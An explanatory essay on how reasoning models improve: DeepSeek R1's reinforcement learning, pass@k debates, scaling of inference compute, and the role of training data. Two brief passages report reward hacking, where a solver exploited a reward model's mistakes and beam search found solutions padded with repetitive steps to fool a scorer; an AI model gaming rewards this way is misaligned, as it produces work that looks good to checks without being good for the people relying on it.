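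The final R1-Zero run was cheap for a result of this size, taking about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. That figure excludes the cost of the base model and of earlier experiments on a smaller model.

R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a larger set that included ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. These stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, so nearly all of the mathematical improvement came without any human-written chains of thought. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported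 that other groups were trying the same methods on existing models and on subjects beyond mathematics and code.

### What did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek tried grading individual steps, as Lightman and colleagues had done, and gave three reasons for abandoning it during large-scale training. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, when a trained model assigns the rewards, the solver learns to exploit that model's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Step grading still worked well for ranking finished answers.

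Tree search failed for other reasons. It had been central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the systems DeepMind built to master Go and chess. DeepSeek split answers into parts, explored different continuations of each part, and used a second model to estimate which were promising. Text offers far more continuations than a chess position does, and when DeepSeek limited the number it explored, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model guided every step of the search, but it was hard to train. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove that either approach is hopeless.

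The method that remained in use needs problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct.

Reinforcement learning also needs a base model that is good enough. In early trials, it brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. Based on the formula, one reason may be that weaker models too rarely produce a correct answer to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain a success. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will. Size cannot be the only factor, though, because Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics,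 also improved.

Small models gained more from fine-tuning on a large model's output than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on text from R1 instead.

### Pass@k and what the base model could already do

R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems on a single try. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to solve the others, or it may have made reliable what the base model could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then:

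pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, of about 96%. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts, it has probably gained some ability. If the base model catches up as the number of attempts, *k*, grows, training may only have made success more frequent.

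Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained versions solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern also appeared in programming and in problems with images. In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

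It may seem odd that training can raise one number and lower the other. Two imaginary problems show how it happens.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it has lost problem B altogether.

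To check whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck over many attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. Lucky guesses were a particular concern on the AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they examined and for five of the six AIME problems. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a full set of tests. Their evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning is weaker. It includes a comparison of the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, but that covered only two AIME problems.

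Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause this loss of variety, as Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021. As their model trained on the same problems up to 100 times, its accuracy with one guess kept improving, but its success rate within 100 guesses peaked in the first few rounds and then fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the loss is avoidable. The problems at risk are those that the base model solves only occasionally. The paper's method keeps the trained model close to the base model, and how close depends on the problem. This protects solutions the base model already had but does not find new ones.

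### Whether longer training adds new solutions

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result. Researchers at Nvidia gave a partial answer soon afterwards in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it beat its starting model even at large *k* and solved some problems that the starting model never did. The starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, so it was not a plain base model. Still, the result suggests that some earlier studies stopped training too soon or used too narrow a set of problems.

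*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect new solutions. It argues that a model can practise simpler sub-tasks that it sometimes solves, and that getting better at these lets it complete long chains of reasoning that were previously out of reach. This is its reply to the case for elicitation, which is that a model can only strengthen what it already produces because it gets no reward for a solution it never samples.

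Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, every step must be right, and a base model gets each one right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 28,000 attempts, so even a test with 1,024 attempts would usually find nothing. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy per step to 99.5%, the model solves the long problem 37% of the time. This would look like a new ability on pass@1024, even though the base model could already do each individual step. On problems this long, the difference between creating an ability and eliciting one is partly a matter of definition. The benchmarks in Yue and colleagues' study were mostly short enough for a base model to finish by luck. A research-level proof is too long for that, so their result is little evidence about whether sampling a base model many times could replace a reasoning model on such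 proofs.

### Which choices reinforcement learning changes

Two studies from 2026 examined what reinforcement learning changes in a model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, which happened at about 4% of tokens.

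| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own top choice wherever the models disagree, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered about 90% of the improvement, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and that word alone accounted for about a third of the gain. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution once the trained model had made the important choices. Those choices also affected everything after them, and the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

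The result fits elicitation fairly well but doesn't settle the matter, because knowing what to try next is a large part of solving a competition problem, and the borrowed tokens may supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of elicitation, in which training only makes the base model's already probable answers more probable. They imitated this with a sampling method that favours those answers more strongly. It added a few points on the easier MATH problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

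The combined system also kept more variety. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. This comparison doesn't account for the extra compute the combined system needs to run both models at every token.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied chess, where they could measure the probability a model gave to every legal move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

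On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which looks much more like discovery. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on the hard puzzles. These effects partly cancel when a model gets many attempts, which helps explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 barely moved in the larger models. A move with a 4% probability was already available to the model before training, so raising it could still count as elicitation. The chess results do rule out the idea that training sharpens every preference equally, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result on the AIME.

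### A joint scaling law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

The same chess experiments give the most direct evidence so far on how the two stages of training combine. Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and summarised them in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for that stage. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, and g gives the points gained per tenfold increase in C.

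Pretraining affects both the score a model reaches through reinforcement learning and how fast it improves. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and at the largest amounts, their ranking by loss almost perfectly matched their ranking by score (a rank correlation of 0.99). More pretraining tokens also made scores rise faster, while model size had a smaller effect. Suppose one base model scores 40% after 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning and gains 6 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained one scores 50% and gains 8. After 10¹⁸ operations, their scores would be 28% and 34%. The gap grows from 6 points to 10 as both get more reinforcement learning, so the extra points come from the two stages together.

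The formula also implies how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With little compute, nearly all of it should go into pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak model. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These figures are for success on the first attempt. For success within 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute, so the credit each stage deserves depends on which measure is used.

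These were small models playing chess, and the straight-line relationship with log C can hold only until scores approach their ceiling. Shen and colleagues also made a limited check on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter language model saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. As in chess, later checkpoints improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it.

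## Spending more compute on each answer

Spending more inference compute on each answer can raise a model's score after training has ended. A developer trains a model once but uses inference compute every time the model answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token chain of thought from DeepSeek-V3 would use about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations. Pretraining the model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as 4.5 billion such answers would use.

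### Three ways to use the compute

The simplest way to spend more compute on an answer is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, which gives it room to check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a very long chain takes a long time however many chips the developer has.

Another way to spend more compute is to sample many answers in parallel and choose among them, for example by majority vote. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at adding up the primes below 20. Four answers are 77. Three are 78, because the model counted 1 as a prime, and the others are 58, 67 and 75. The vote returns 77, even though six of the ten attempts were wrong.

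Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. The table shows the chance that the majority vote is right if only two answers come up.

| Answers in the vote | Right answer comes up 60% of the time | Right answer comes up 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More votes stop helping once the most common answer to each problem no longer changes. Brown's 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, give the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Voting raised its score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped rising before 100 samples.

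A checker can pick out a correct answer even when a model rarely produces one. In September 2024, OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many candidate programs, and the system used test cases and a learned score to choose 50. It earned 213 points. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model earned 362, above the gold-medal threshold, so it could evidently write much better programs than the system could pick out.

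The third way is to search over partial solutions. In beam search, for example, a model writes 16 possible first steps and a second model scores them. The system keeps the best four, has the first model write four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. This wastes less compute on bad openings, but it needs reliable scores for unfinished solutions, which DeepSeek found hard to get.

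Extra compute helps little when a problem only requires recalling a fact. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Noam Brown contrasted naming the capital of Bhutan with solving a Sudoku. Someone who doesn't know the capital won't work it out even with two years of thought, but more thought can help with a Sudoku because a solution is hard to find and easy to check.

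### Search in poker and Go

Before joining OpenAI, Brown built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University with Tuomas Sandholm. In 2015, their program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of winnings). Brown and Sandholm (2015) reported in *Claudico* that over a million core hours of computation went into the program. Brown said in a Stanford lecture that the programs of that period did nearly all their work in advance and then acted almost instantly from a lookup table, while the professionals sometimes thought for five minutes about a difficult hand.

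Brown tested how much a program would gain from search, which means working out a better strategy during play. Brown measured exploitability, the amount a program would lose to an opponent that plays perfectly against it. Making the stored strategy about 100 times more detailed, which Brown compares to adding parameters, cut exploitability by half. Adding search cut it to about a seventh. Extrapolating from programs without search, Brown estimated that a model would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match this. In the first three or four years of the PhD, Brown had scaled models up by a factor of about 100.

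The estimate comes from a medium-sized version of poker and extrapolates far beyond any program that existed. One halving per factor of 100 would give about 400,000, so only the order of magnitude means much. In his later TED talk (transcript on VoiceTube), Brown made the stronger claim that 20 seconds of thinking matched a model 100,000 times larger that was also trained for 100,000 times longer.

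Brown and Sandholm published the search method in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that their next program, Libratus, computed an overall strategy in advance and worked out the details during play. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. Libratus had also used about three times as much computation in advance as Claudico, so the two matches alone don't isolate the effect of search.

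A later program, Pluribus, is stronger evidence that method mattered more than hardware. It beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, running on 28 processor cores after training that cost less than $150. Brown believes that someone could have built it 20 years earlier if they had known how. Other poker researchers had tried search, but it made experiments slow and expensive, and the field's annual competition limited computation during play. Brown thinks researchers neglected search mainly because nobody expected it to have such a large effect.

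The estimate for Go is similar. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 5,200 Elo points with search but only about 3,000 without it, well below the best humans. Brown's rule of thumb is that gaining 120 points requires doubling either search or both model size and training. Closing a gap of 2,000 points without search would therefore take about 17 doublings of model size and training, an increase of roughly 100,000 times.

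These results don't carry over directly to language models. Search in a game relies on exact rules, and even the method used for Go did not work in poker. In Imbue's podcast episode *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), Brown said that the amount of compute language models used for inference was "still fixed" and that a general way to use more would bring "huge, huge gains". Extra compute also helps only if the base model is good enough. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown said that the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years.

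### When extra thinking beat a larger model

A month before o1 came out, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how far extra compute at inference could replace a larger language model. The researchers tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

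The best way to use the compute depended on how hard the problem was. Beam search did better than independent samples on fairly hard problems. On easy ones it got worse as compute increased, apparently because the search found solutions that exploited mistakes in the scoring model, including some padded with repetitive steps. Having the model revise its own answers worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually close. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the model for this, because prompting models to correct themselves had mostly failed. The fine-tuned model still turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system had to choose among all the versions. Using the best method for each level of difficulty gave about the same accuracy as picking the best of many independent samples, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

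They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. For a fair comparison, both had to use the same total compute over training and use. If the larger model is *M* times the size, the smaller one can spend this many times more compute on each answer:

M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it saw in pretraining. The factor of 3 is the ratio of the six operations per parameter for a training token to the two for a generated one. A model that will answer few questions can use a lot of compute on each. The smaller model gets about 260 times the compute per answer when R is 0.16, but only about 16 times when R is 22, because generating that many tokens takes more compute than the smaller model saves in training.

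The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on harder ones when R was low. The larger model did better on hard problems, and on a wider range of problems when R was high. On the hardest fifth of problems, no method of using more inference compute helped much. Like reinforcement learning, extra attempts helped little when the model almost never found a solution.

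Some choices in the setup favoured the smaller model. Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, and they assumed that the larger model would train on the same amount of text, which is not the best use of compute under the Chinchilla rule. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported a larger effect, in which a model with 1 billion parameters and the right search method beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared methods on eight open models and found that no method was always best.

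### The two curves for o1

OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly, one with training compute and the other with compute spent thinking. Compute was on a logarithmic scale and both lines were nearly straight, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute by the same factor. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes.

Reinforcement learning also changed how much extra compute could improve scores. Taking a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The same method raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 answers with a learned score raised it to 93%. GPT-4o with 64 answers still scored far below o1 with one. The comparison is imperfect because one o1 answer could be very long, and 64 short answers are not equivalent to one long one, but sampling more answers from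 GPT-4o clearly didn't reproduce the gain.

### How much longer thinking explains

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a measure called compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for earlier models in the same family, then used it to estimate the compute needed to reach the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain was about ninefold. Their central estimate across several models and three benchmarks was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100.

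Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking time. This comparison assumes that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking then measures the effect of training, and the further gain from switching extended thinking on measures the effect of thinking time. The two effects were roughly equal. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute about threefold, because the factors multiply.

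In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Ho and Berg had noted this as a source of uncertainty but still counted the gain between the two models as training. Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below it at its own answer length. He credited that gap to reinforcement learning and the further gains from longer answers to inference.

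| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord disagrees with Ho and Berg partly because they treat answer length differently. On MATH, Ord's line rises by 28 points for answers up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. Answers two to three times as long therefore add 6 to 9 points. Crediting those points to training instead would raise its share from 18% to between 35% and 44%. Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the units, since Ho and Berg compared multiples of compute and Ord compared percentage points. Ord's highest share for inference, on a set of practice competition problems called OTIS Mock AIME, also depends on fitting a straight line to scores that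 cannot fall below zero. Ord acknowledges that a curve would fit better, but found that inference still contributed more than training.

Both analyses lack a key comparison, because nobody measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens would have helped little, as GPT-4o's votes suggest, then most of the 28 points on MATH required both the training and the longer answers. Ord's split is more useful for estimating what a user will pay, since tokens cost money however the model learned to use them. It is less useful for explaining what caused the breakthrough, because Ord also holds that reinforcement learning made the long chains of thought productive.

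### The price of more reinforcement learning

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that each of o1's two curves covered a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, extra thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the training line was about half as steep, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart for o3 roughly fits this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

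Developers could accept such poor returns at first because they used so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord expected that further gains from reinforcement learning would soon require large increases in total compute.

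Ord offers a reason for the low returns in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write over 10,000 tokens before a check tells it only whether the answer was right. That result carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome was predictable. For a problem the model solves with probability *p*, the average is:

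−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at *p* = 50% but only 0.08 bits at 1%. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning therefore supplies at most 1/30,000 as much information per token as pretraining. With a million tokens per attempt, the gap grows to a factor of millions.

The calculation gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn, and Ord cautions that the usefulness of the information matters too. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, less than a megabyte, while 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining at 3 bits each supplied about 44 trillion bits. R1-Zero still made a large gain on the AIME, so a small amount of well-targeted information can evidently improve a model greatly when the base model already has most of the skills. Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning produces deep improvements on the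 tasks developers choose but generalises poorly to others.

### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer answers, but disputes that the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch also objects that the factor of 10,000 rests on a few points from charts without numbers, and argues that better training algorithms can make the curve much steeper.

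Spending can also rise because models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, also from February 2026, proposes comparing the cost of a model's work with what a person would charge for it. If a model spends $5 on a $100 task and its successor spends $50 on a $1,000 task, spending has grown tenfold but the successor is equally good value. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, although its charts are illustrative and use invented numbers.

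The best test since then is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same tools and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits. The models could keep submitting new answers, and in one of the two conditions they were told whether each answer was right, which is feedback few users could give. Scores on FrontierMath and several other benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budgets, while others gained less. This supports Ord's view that inference compute matters a great deal. But newer models usually scored higher than older ones at the same large budgets and solved harder tasks, so inference compute cannot explain all of the progress between generations. The experiment can't show how much of the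 rest came from reinforcement learning, since pretraining and other methods changed too.

Developers have kept extending the time models spend thinking. According to Brown's 2026 slides, o1 thinks for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model for hours, while systems built around current models run for days or weeks. Time may come to limit research as much as money does, because an experiment on a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least that long.

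Ord's broader worry that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence looks less justified than it did in 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, and models can now solve more problems without writing out their steps. The ECI was still on its post-2024 trend in September. Better methods could have produced the same improvements, so these improvements do not refute Ord's view on compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicted only slight slowing in 2026 and a clearer effect from 2027, with the boost from scaling falling by about half.

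## Data and training problems

The number of training tokens is part of scale, because pretraining compute rises in proportion to it. The content of those tokens can count as a separate cause, because developers can change it without changing the model's size, its compute or the rule that updates it, and then compare the results. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of content, because much of the training material now comes from other models, which took compute and good methods to build.

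Four kinds of training data matter most for reasoning: text with a lot of mathematics and code, worked solutions written by people, solutions generated by models, and problems whose answers a program can check.

### Mathematical text

Minerva, Google's model for mathematics, is a clear early example of what developers now call midtraining, an extra stage of training on different text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took the finished PaLM models and kept training them to predict the next token. They collected 38.5 billion tokens, roughly half from web pages containing mathematics and half from scientific preprints, and mixed in a little of PaLM's original text. They preserved the mathematical notation when cleaning the web pages, so the training text contained whole formulas.

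| Parameters | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The smallest Minerva model scored higher on MATH than a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself rather than the content of the new text, since the smallest model trained on 164 billion more tokens. But the largest trained on only 26 billion more and still nearly quadrupled its MATH score. The largest model gained only two points on GSM8K's school problems, which suggests that the new text mainly supplied algebra and techniques that ordinary web pages seldom contain.

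### Small sets of worked solutions

People wrote the solutions to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, and OpenAI needed those solutions and a verifier to get GPT-3 to 55% on the benchmark. By 2025, far fewer examples were enough to train models to solve much harder problems.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 817 problems with worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. They started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small model solved within a few attempts, and kept those that even R1 often failed to solve. They gathered solutions from official answers, human experts and reasoning models, then selected the ones with clear structure and frequent checking. People therefore wrote only some of the solutions, and they contributed as much by choosing solutions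 as by writing them.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 solutions from a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers stopped it from ending its chain of thought and inserted the word "Wait".

The table compares these results with those from other ways of training 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. NuminaMath is a large collection of competition problems with step-by-step solutions, and OpenThoughts is a collection of solutions by R1.

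| Training material | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, random selection | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| s1, random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% |
| s1, final selection | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| s1, whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek's set of R1 outputs | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Checkable problems, reinforcement learning only | not stated | 47.0% |

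These scores are only roughly comparable, because the AIME has just 30 problems and the two groups got different scores, 16.5% and 26.7%, for the same starting model. Still, training on 100,000 poorly chosen solutions made the model worse, while training on about 1,000 well-chosen ones at least nearly doubled its score. Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. Training on the best level gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

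"Less is more" overstates the evidence, however. Muennighoff and colleagues found no substantial gain from training on their full pool of 59,000 examples, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples produced a much better model than either small set did, although it also used a different teacher and started from the plain base model.

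The small sets probably taught a way of working more than they taught mathematics. Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1 reached a correct answer, yet training on them still improved the model. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already supplied the reasoning ability and fine-tuning activated it. Ye and colleagues tested a similar idea by training an older Qwen model on the same 817 examples as a newer one. The two models had the same architecture and number of parameters, but the older one's pretraining data contained a smaller amount of good mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, 47 points below the newer model. The comparison cannot show whether the quality or the amount of pretraining text made the difference, but it shows that the 817 examples worked only on a model that pretraining had prepared.

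### Distillation and direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek found that distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on other tests as well as the AIME. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 71.6% across four tests of mathematics, science and programming after training on R1's outputs, and 58.5% after reinforcement learning alone. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the French company Mistral found a much smaller advantage when it repeated the comparison with its own models, 60.7% against 58.9%.

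A teacher model gives the student a target at every token instead of a single judgement of the whole answer. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that gives the student more information than the teacher's finished answers alone. The student, a smaller model, first learns from those answers. It then writes its own, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each possible token towards the teacher's. Alibaba built six of its smaller Qwen3 models this way.

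A training signal with more information per token is not always better. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in a September 2026 podcast that imitation makes a model match every token of an example, including many that don't matter, while reinforcement learning passes on only whether the answer was right. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported his argument in 张雅琦's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement). On the same podcast, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that open models now all write like Claude because so many developers distil from it.

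Distilled skills can also be narrow. The smallest model DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, it scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%. Distillation explains how reasoning spread quickly to small models, but not how the teacher model learned to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

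### Problems with automatic checks

R1-Zero showed that training on checkable problems can improve a model without any worked solutions. DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which then scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released the underlying model before that exam took place, so the exam questions could not have been in the pretraining text.

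A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. Other work needs an environment, which consists of the actions a model can take and the software that responds to them. Each task in the environment has an instruction and a grader. An environment for programming might contain a code repository with a bug. The model edits files and runs programs, and the grader checks whether tests that used to fail now pass. Another might be a copy of a booking website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

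A small number of problems can be enough if developers choose them well. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in the reasoning stage of Qwen3's training. Those pairs had to cover many subjects, be new to the model, and be as hard as possible without exceeding its ability. To find such problems, developers have models attempt a great many candidates, so even a small dataset can take a lot of compute to build. Alibaba then ran a further stage across more than 20 domains but did not publish the number of examples.

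In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Once the model solves a task in around 70% of attempts, developers may drop that task for harder ones.

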